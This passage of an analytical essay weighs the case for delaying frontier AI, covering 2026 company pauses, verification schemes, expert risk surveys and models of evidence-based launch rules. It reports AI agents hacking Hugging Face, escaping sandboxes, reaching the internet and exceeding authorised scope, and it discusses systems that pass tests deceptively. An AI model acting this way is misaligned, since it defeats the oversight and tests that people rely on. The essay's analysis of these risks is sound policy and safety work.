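| OpenAI, summer | Some reinforcement learning on its latest models | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, summer | Riskier reinforcement learning and outside cyber tests | Its models' break-ins at real organisations during tests | Several weeks |
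| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | A research model's access to the internet | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model | None | At least six weeks |

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic described its pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) connects both companies' pauses to agents that had acted on the internet without permission.

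The September pause was broader. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, so OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its other test environments. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October.

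Eleven days of work therefore removed some dangers, which supports the view that short delays are useful when capable systems are available to help. But OpenAI alone decided when the work was finished. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses during an earlier review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both groups it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

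OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra publicly in October. Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September, said the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving a release protects customers and outsiders, but it may not slow research, because the company can still use the model to build the next one.

Anthropic's latest delay addresses that problem more directly. Besides postponing pre-training, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones. It has also held back full internal use of one frontier model and suspended public releases of new ones. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) points out that the 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends writing into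 law, and attributes the difference to pressure from competitors and investors. Anthropic had gone public earlier in November.

Amodei says no incident caused the delay. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers have moved from expanding the models' capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following them. The company has also fixed over 18,000 vulnerabilities in its systems. Smaller research projects continue, which Amodei admits will make up for part of the lost time.

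In early December 2026, OpenAI is training its frontier models again, while Anthropic has put off its next frontier model until January at the earliest. Anthropic says it will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. A six-week delay is short compared with the delays people are asking for. At the present rate, the length of tasks AI can do grows by about 27% in six weeks.

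In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's six-week delay is consistent with that decision if the company believes that it now has such a lead, or that it will lose little ground in six weeks. But a company that pauses only when it expects to lose little ground is making a much weaker commitment than one that promises to pause whenever its models are unsafe. None of the pauses in 2026 shows what a company would do if stopping meant losing first place. Amodei says that only a law can ensure that everyone complies.

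### How a delay can backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides postponing the benefits of AI. He calls many of them quite plausible but does not estimate how likely they are. Some would apply to any delay, but most depend on who imposes it.

A national pause might simply move the work abroad, to less careful developers or less cooperative states. Supporters reply that not all frontier development could move quickly, because training the most capable models takes enormous data centres and foreign developers would have fewer American advances to copy. This is a good answer for a delay of up to a year. For longer delays, the objection is largely correct, which is why the AI Futures Project wants national rules to grow into international ones.

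Research could also move into the military if the rules exempted national security. Bostrom fears this would lead to more work on destructive uses, less democratic oversight, less competent alignment research and a greater risk that someone uses AI to stage a coup. The best response is to allow no exemption. Bostrom accepts that an international ban on all new frontier systems might avoid some of these dangers if inspectors could verify it. Refusing an exemption would not work for a national slowdown, because a government that fears falling behind China will be reluctant to restrain its own armed forces.

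The apparatus needed to enforce a delay might also push a country, or the whole world, towards totalitarianism. Supporters answer that inspectors would watch a small number of giant data centres, not ordinary people's computers. The AI Futures Project also prefers rules that are hard to abuse. A requirement to use 70% of computing power to serve customers applies equally to every company, whereas an official who judges each company's risk could punish one that the government dislikes. AI auditors could help protect trade secrets, since operators can wipe the auditors' memories after an inspection.

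That reply weakens as the delay gets longer. Once small laboratories could train dangerous AI, inspectors would have to watch them too. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, accepts that completely stopping progress in chips and algorithms could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions", and considers this a reason to finish the work sooner. A three-year delay would need much less surveillance than a thirty-year one.

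A temporary halt might also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps putting it off, since people might prefer to wait a little longer each time the launch date came. Even if each person's preferences stayed consistent, the people in charge might always be healthy and middle-aged, with little to lose by waiting another decade. He thinks competition would usually prevent this, but a strict worldwide ban would remove the competition. A halt would also be harder to end if it began with a mass movement against AI than if it began with a technical decision by officials.

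The AI Futures Project's plan partly addresses this by raising the limit on capabilities in steps, so that progress does not stop permanently. Governments could also write an end date into the law and require a new vote to extend it. Supporters of a slowdown can add that most arms agreements fail by ending too soon. But these points do not fully answer Bostrom, because an agreement strong enough to last for decades could also outlast its purpose.

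Bostrom also mentions that a pause might cause a recession, after which people would see the world as a fight over limited resources. The AI Futures Project's proposals would let companies keep selling their existing models, which should reduce the economic harm. The proposals might still hurt investors who have paid for rapid growth, and data centres built for training would need other customers.

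Even a failed campaign for a pause could provoke a backlash. Bostrom worries that AI companies would close ranks, play down the risks and push safety researchers aside, or that warnings would lose credibility if no catastrophe followed. So far the companies have not closed ranks. Many of their employees signed the July letter, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI now ask for regulation. Some other dangers he lists, such as political extremism and more intense competition between countries, could take years to appear.

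### How rivals could check on each other

If one side of an agreement suspects the other of cheating, it has a reason to cheat too, and accusations could themselves start a conflict. The AI Futures Project therefore designed its plan for governments that do not trust each other. As Astral Codex Ten explains, the two governments would proceed roughly as follows:

1. They take joint control of the supply of new chips. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, nearly all in the United States, China or countries that depend on them.
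2. They find the existing chips from sales records and from the enormous amounts of electricity that large data centres use.
3. They move those chips to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can inspect the other's work.
4. They install equipment that shows what the chips are doing, and auditors check that nobody has tampered with it.

The equipment in the last step does not exist yet, and Alexander thinks it would take one or two years to develop. The AI Futures Project mentions devices that monitor a data centre's network traffic, and changes to chips that would let them run AI models but not train new ones. If a crisis forced an agreement before any of this was ready, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a while. Developing the equipment in advance would make a pause less disruptive and easier to trust.

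Bostrom suggests a more modest version. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when dangerous systems were close to being built, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors could verify that the biggest data centres were idle. An idle data centre is much easier to recognise than a permitted kind of research. Such a pause would carry less risk of leading to a permanent ban, but it would probably last months rather than years.

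### Why an agreement may run out

Even a well-designed agreement could end before safety researchers have finished. Astral Codex Ten gives three reasons, the first of which is politics. The START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted for decades, but Russia's war in Ukraine led to the suspension of New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, by Astral Codex Ten's account, barely lasted two years.

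The risk that an agreement will collapse is a much greater problem for long delays than for short ones. If an agreement has a 10% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 73% chance of lasting three years but only a 35% chance of lasting ten. Someone who thinks three more years would make advanced AI acceptable can therefore be fairly optimistic about treaties, but if safety needs ten years, the race will probably restart first, with chips and algorithms that built up during the delay.

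Hidden chips are the second reason. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. A government could secretly train AI on the other 1.5%, but the group calculates that the government would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage that way. One reader of the plan on LessWrong asked why a secret project would need so long for work that would take about a year in an open race.

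As a rough calculation, suppose takeoff needs as much computing as all of a country's chips could do in one year with today's algorithms. If the country has hidden 1.5% of its chips and adds no more, how soon it could reach takeoff depends on how fast algorithms improve.

| Time for algorithms to become twice as efficient | Time needed with 1.5% of chips | Time needed with 0.5% of chips |
|---|---|---|
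| They never improve | 67 years | 200 years |
| 3 years | 12 years | 17 years |
| 2 years | 9 years | 12 years |
| 1 year | 5.6 years | 7.1 years |

On these assumptions, a secret project needs more than a decade only if algorithms take much longer than a year to double in efficiency. If they double every year, finding two thirds of the hidden chips would delay the project by only a year and a half. The AI Futures Project argues that publishing research discourages companies from looking for new algorithms, because competitors could copy them. But a secret project could also copy any algorithms that were published.

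Alexander's third reason is that better technology also makes an agreement harder to enforce against everyone else. If the cost of training a given system halved every year, a system that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $1 million in ten years. At some point a university could afford to train it, and inspecting large data centres would not detect the training. He concludes that an agreement has to achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

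None of these problems rules out a delay of a few years. They mostly limit how far governments could extend one if alignment turned out to be hard.

### Is it really a race?

The AI Futures Project paid a consultant to criticise its scenario. The consultant complained that the scenario is optimistic about some things and pessimistic about others, so readers cannot tell whether the project recommends a particular step or merely considers it the best it can get. For example, the American government makes wise decisions throughout the scenario, but the United States and China can never trust each other enough to do without strict verification.

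The critic thinks this exaggerates the rivalry. Long before superintelligence, AI would disrupt politics inside both countries. Republicans and Democrats would each fear that the other might use it against them, and China's leaders would worry about losing control of their population. Both governments might then become cautious for domestic reasons. Assuming there is a race could make one more likely. An agreement that grew out of each country's own laws would be sturdier than one imposed from the top, which might also help leaders consolidate their power at home.

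The critic raises a similar objection to the schedule, in which five centuries of progress happen in five years and AI gets great power in 2040. The critic says this is faster than almost anyone wants, and that the scenario could make slower options look politically impossible. Ordinary people would have little chance to understand the handover, let alone consent to it.

The argument about domestic politics is a useful correction because it offers a route to delay that does not begin with a treaty. But the critic's example of domestic concerns coming first is the Cold War, which also produced tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, so leaders can be distracted by problems at home and still race. Verification also protects a cooperative government from a less cooperative successor. And if the critic is right that both countries will want to slow down, inspections should be easier to agree on.

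### Where the two governments stand

The United States and China have agreed to talk about the risks of AI, but neither has committed to delaying AI development. In September 2026 they set up a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it.

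*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described US aims for the dialogue with China before the next meeting. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, but said they would go on competing. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

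Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip rules. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The same day, Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

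The most specific result concerns the military use of AI. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement, but the accounts from Bessent and Chinese state media are narrower.

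These steps could still help a later agreement. Governments that already share testing methods would find it easier to define a limit on capabilities, and a channel for incidents could keep a suspected violation from becoming a crisis. China also has a reason to accept limits, since it is behind and verified parity would improve its position. The main obstacle now seems to be American, because the president wants to protect the lead rather than use it to slow down.

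Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Even if they agreed there to limit advanced AI and work on the monitoring equipment began at once, Alexander's estimate implies that the equipment would not be ready until the end of 2027 or 2028. Some of the AI Futures Project's staff expect the automated coder by then.

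## Deciding when the size of the risk is disputed

Governments may have to decide on an agreement before experts settle how dangerous advanced AI is. Some well-informed people put the risk at 5% and others at 50%, and the best length of delay can be very different under the two estimates.

### How far the estimates differ

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. One of its questions asks how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The median answer to this question was 5%, but the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from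 artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026).

AI Impacts carried out the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the survey went to 19,874 researchers and about 10% replied. The median estimate doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People probably answer mostly in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median that far. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles as 1% and 25%, so a quarter of the respondents saw at least 25 times as much risk as another quarter did.

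The low response rate could have biased the results. On the extreme assumption that everyone who did not reply would have answered zero, the true mean would be below 2%. AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few people from the leading companies. The respondents also disagreed about which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, with 34% choosing a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

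In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel a different question, which was how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the median expert's estimate for the period to 2100 as 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

Some researchers at AI companies give much higher figures. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment work, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also gives a figure of at least 10%, which he calls "ridiculously high", in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In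 *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70%.

| Who | Outcome | Period and condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' respondents, 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None stated | 10% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Over 10% of people die | By 2100, slow progress to 2030 | 2% (median) |
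| The same experts | Over 10% of people die | By 2100, rapid progress to 2030 | 10% (median) |
| Hubinger | Extinction | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Irving | Extinction | None stated | About 50% |
| Williams | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

The people who speak publicly are not a random sample. Irving and Nanda both appeared in a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the organisers found people through their own contacts and admit that safety staff are over-represented. Other experts reject such estimates altogether. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told Scripps News for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that people must be able to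 prove or disprove a scientific claim.

Asking AI systems about the risk does not help much. Kauk put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The answers vary far less than people's do, probably because the models were trained on similar texts, including published surveys. Treating them as extra evidence would count the same human opinions twice.

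### Why the numbers are hard to compare

The estimates in the table concern different outcomes. Most of humanity could survive a catastrophe that killed 10% of people, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that even the collapse of civilisation does not imply extinction. Disempowerment might kill nobody. In an earlier Forecasting Research Institute project with sceptics and worried experts, very low self-reported well-being could also count as an existential catastrophe (*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*).

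Models of delay use the chance that a launch goes wrong if it happens on a given date, and none of the estimates is quite that number. For example, someone might put the chance of extinction within ten years at 10%, and the chance that anyone builds superintelligence in that time at 50%. If all of the extinction risk comes from superintelligence, a launch has a 20% chance of causing extinction.

Some forecasters also allow for a government response. Williams's estimate is 70% if there is none. If he thought regulation or a slowdown was likely and would work well, his overall estimate could be 20%. One of Hanania's readers suspects that some people with low forecasts already assume governments will ban or restrict the technology. Using such a forecast to argue against restrictions would be circular.

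The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters put the risk eight percentage points lower if progress is slow than if it is rapid, but a deliberate delay might not lower the risk by that much. Progress might be slow because the research is hard, and such a world could be safer for reasons that a deliberate delay would not reproduce. The forecasters' reasons still partly support using the difference to estimate the value of a delay, since both optimists and pessimists wrote that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt.

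Experts still disagree after allowing for all this. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, in which academics were more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth. Company staff see the newest systems first, but they may also have joined because they already expected such growth.

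Another of Hanania's readers thinks a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction justify much the same policy, but that depends on whose interests count. Suppose each year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk. If future generations count and the background existential risk is 0.1% a year, the best wait is about 7 years if the risk starts at 2% and 27 years if it starts at 17%, so a three-year delay makes sense either way. If only people alive now count, and they die at today's rate, the best wait is about nine years if the risk starts at 17%, but launching at once is best if it starts at 2%.

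### Does irreversibility settle it?

Many people think uncertainty is itself a reason to wait. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, sees a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. The argument from irreversibility runs as follows:

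1. If a launch ends in extinction or permanent loss of control, nobody can undo it.
2. People can end a delay whenever they choose.
3. During the delay, they will learn more about the risk or reduce it.
4. It is better to keep both options open while learning than to give one up for good.
5. Therefore advanced AI should wait.

The first premise is true of those outcomes, though not of every disaster that the surveys count. The second is only partly true, because a government can lift a ban but cannot bring back the people who died while it was in force. Some of them would have lived if a successful launch had come earlier, so a delay has to reduce the risk by enough to outweigh those deaths. If only people alive now count and success brings very long lives, a three-year delay starting from a 20% risk has to lower that risk by about two percentage points to break even.

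A delay might also become permanent, as Bostrom fears. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year. A launch today has an 80% chance of success, and a launch in three years has an 85.4% chance. If never launching were as bad as a failed launch, the delay would be worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent were below about 6%. If the risk instead halved every year, the limit would be about 18%.

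That comparison overstates the harm of the delay if future generations count, because humanity could reverse a "permanent" ban a century later but could not reverse extinction. For people alive now, the comparison is fairly accurate on Bostrom's assumptions, since a permanent ban would leave them 40 more years of life instead of 1,400. If AI would extend life only modestly, a permanent ban would harm them much less than a failed launch.

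The third premise matters most. If waiting neither reduces the risk nor teaches anybody anything, keeping the option open has no value. Information is also valuable only if it could change the decision. In Bostrom's simplest model, where the only choice is now or never, a person who accepts any risk below 97% would launch whether the risk was 20% or 80%, so they would gain nothing from finding out which it was. If they could also launch later, the same information would be valuable, because a higher risk justifies a longer wait.

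The argument therefore supports a delay that has a purpose and a credible way to end, but it gives little support to waiting for its own sake. Deciding how long to wait requires an estimate of what the time will achieve.

### A rule that responds to evidence

Bostrom's testing model replaces a fixed launch date with a rule for when to launch. Developers do not know the system's initial risk, but they test the system repeatedly as safety work lowers that risk. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. After each result, the decision-maker updates the risk estimate and either launches or keeps working on safety. Bostrom finds the best rule by calculating backwards from the last possible date, comparing the value of launching with the value of waiting at each step.

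A smaller example shows how the updating works. Suppose the risk is either 20% or 80%, and both are equally likely, so the expected risk is 50%. The safer system passes a test 80% of the time and the more dangerous one 20% of the time. Half of all tests therefore end in a pass:

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

After a pass, the chance that the system is the safer one is 0.4/0.5, or 80%. The expected risk is then

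0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 80% = 32%

A failure raises the estimate to 68% in the same way. If the system stays unchanged, two passes in a row lower the estimate to 24%, while a pass followed by a failure returns it to 50%.

Suppose three years of safety work would halve either risk. Developers could follow a rule of launching at once after a pass and waiting three years after a failure. The chance of success would be 68% after a pass, and 66% after a failure and three years of work. On average, the rule would succeed 67% of the time and delay launch by a year and a half. If everyone instead waited a year and a half, whatever the evidence, the chance of success would be about 65%. The rule does better because the delay falls mostly on the systems that need it.

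The gain of about two percentage points is modest because a single pass or failure is fairly weak evidence of how risky a system is. Bostrom also finds that testing helps by only a small percentage, which he attributes partly to having made the tests rare and insensitive. His tests can separate a terrible system from one that is not obviously terrible, but not a 10% risk from a 20% one. In most of his cases, the best rule leads to a launch within a year or two, with longer waits for systems that keep failing. Real tests could also show researchers what to fix, a benefit the model leaves out.

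Such a rule also needs a definition of "good enough". Tests of this kind cannot demonstrate that a system meets a strict limit. To show with 95% confidence that a risk is below 2%, developers would need about 150 independent tests without a failure. For a limit of one in a million, they would need about three million.

### When tests mislead or nobody acts on them

A dangerous system that recognised tests could pass them all, while a safer system would still fail occasionally. In the small example, each pass would therefore be evidence that the system was dangerous, but people who trusted the tests would grow more confident that it was safe.

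| Passes in a row | Risk if tests work as intended | Risk if the dangerous system always passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 32% | 53% |
| 2 | 24% | 57% |
| 3 | 21% | 60% |

With such a system, the rule of launching after a pass would succeed only 51% of the time, hardly better than launching everything immediately, and the fixed wait of a year and a half would be much safer. Even if the test were merely uninformative, like a coin toss, the rule would do slightly worse than the fixed wait. So a rule based on evidence is better than a fixed date only if the evidence is good. Where testers suspect deception, a minimum waiting period combined with tests is safer than tests alone, provided they use the time to look for hidden aims by other means.

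Developers could also defeat the rule by repeating a test without changing the system and reporting only the best result. A system with an 80% risk would then have an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. Every result therefore has to count, and someone other than the developer has to see them all.

A test makes no difference if a company releases a system that fails it. It is uncertain whether governments would stop such a release. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert sees a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union restricts the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but only after their release. If a law set out in advance which test results would lengthen a delay and which would end it, less would be left to the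 judgement of officials under pressure, and a permanent ban would be less likely.

### If AI is a normal technology

A delay would look very different if AI turned out to be a "normal technology", as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI may eventually transform society, but think this will take decades, because companies, professions and laws have to adapt before new abilities have much effect. They compare AI to electricity. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the way people worked in them.

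On this view, a delay of a few years would add little safety. Society would have time to adapt anyway, and people would discover most dangers by using the technology and then fix them, as they did with cars and aircraft. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, such as better cyber defences and stronger institutions, to rules that keep AI in a few hands. They think such rules could concentrate power and leave society less able to cope when something goes wrong.

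A delay would also lead to fewer deaths each year than in Bostrom's models, because it would not postpone a sudden cure for ageing. But the deaths could still add up. Suppose AI prevents 1% of deaths in its first year, 2% in its second, and so on. A three-year delay would then lead to up to 1.9 million more deaths in each later year. If the delay also lowered a 1% risk of extinction by 10% a year, it would save about 22 million expected lives among people alive now. The additional deaths would exceed that number after about 13 years. The true toll is probably lower, because if slow adoption is what limits AI's benefits, waiting three years for better models delays those benefits by less than three years.

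Some evidence suggests that adoption will be slow. According to Portfolio, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030. But a takeoff could happen without hospitals and law firms adopting AI, because it requires only that AI companies use their own systems for research, which they already do extensively. The more of the research process AI can handle alone, the less protection slow adoption elsewhere provides.

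In a joint article published in November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with their opponents from the AI Futures Project that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, and that governments should watch for a secret, rapid acceleration of AI research. They disagree mainly about how likely this is. A rule that took effect only when AI could automate most AI research would suit both sides fairly well. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, it would rarely apply, although companies would still have to pay for monitoring.

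### Uncertainty about the moral view

A government might know the risk exactly and still be unsure whether future generations should count. It could follow whichever moral view seems most likely to be right. Or it could weigh each view by its probability, as it would with uncertain facts, an approach that the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord have defended.

These approaches can give very different answers. Suppose someone is 90% confident that only people alive now count, and gives a 10% chance to the view that extinction is 1,000 times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive. If they follow the likelier view, a one-year delay is justified only if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.78 percentage points, the share of people who die in a year. If they weigh both views, a reduction of about 0.008 points is enough, because extinction is so much worse on the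 less likely view.

Critics of weighing object that a very unlikely view could determine the decision if its stakes were enormous. It is also unclear how to compare the units of two moral theories. Bostrom's "moral parliament" avoids some of these problems by having imagined delegates for each view bargain, with influence in proportion to the view's probability. In this example, the majority would care most about early cures and the minority about extinction. They could agree to delay only the most general systems and leave medical AI in use.

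Whether future generations count matters less to the case for a short delay when the risk is high. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about 11 years counting only the living and 29 years counting future generations too, so a three-year delay is acceptable either way. At a 5% risk, the median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, it is best to launch immediately if only the living count, and to wait about 16 years if future generations count too. Agreement about the size of the risk could therefore remove much of the moral disagreement over a short delay, but only if the risk turned out to be high or safety progress fast.

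### The most optimistic developer

When any one of several developers can launch, the launch date depends on the one that thinks the risk is lowest. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. It can happen without greed or rivalry, because developers who all want what is best for humanity will still make different errors in estimating the risk, and the one that underestimates it most will launch first.

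Suppose the true risk is 40% and falls by a fifth each year, and every developer sincerely plans to launch when its own estimate falls below 10%. A developer with an accurate estimate would launch after about 6.2 years. One that thinks the risk is half its real size would launch 3.1 years too early, because the risk takes that long to halve. If there are five developers with independent errors, and about two thirds of estimates fall within a factor of two of the truth, the first launch comes on average 3.6 years too early, when the true risk is roughly 22%. A three-year delay would not fully make up for this if the same developers still decided when it ended.

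An error of a factor of two is small compared with the spread in the surveys. More developers would make the problem worse, and with ten, the first launch would come almost five years early. If the developers relied on the same tests, their estimates would be closer together, which would weaken the curse, but a flaw in those tests would skew all the estimates.

Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position should give weight to others' decisions not to act. Developers could share their evidence and agree to launch only when the median estimate of the risk is low enough. A regulator could impose the same rule on companies that would not follow it voluntarily. Giving every party a veto would create the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic party would then set the date. If the United States and China both had to approve each step, either could prolong the delay by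 overestimating the risk or deliberately exaggerating it.
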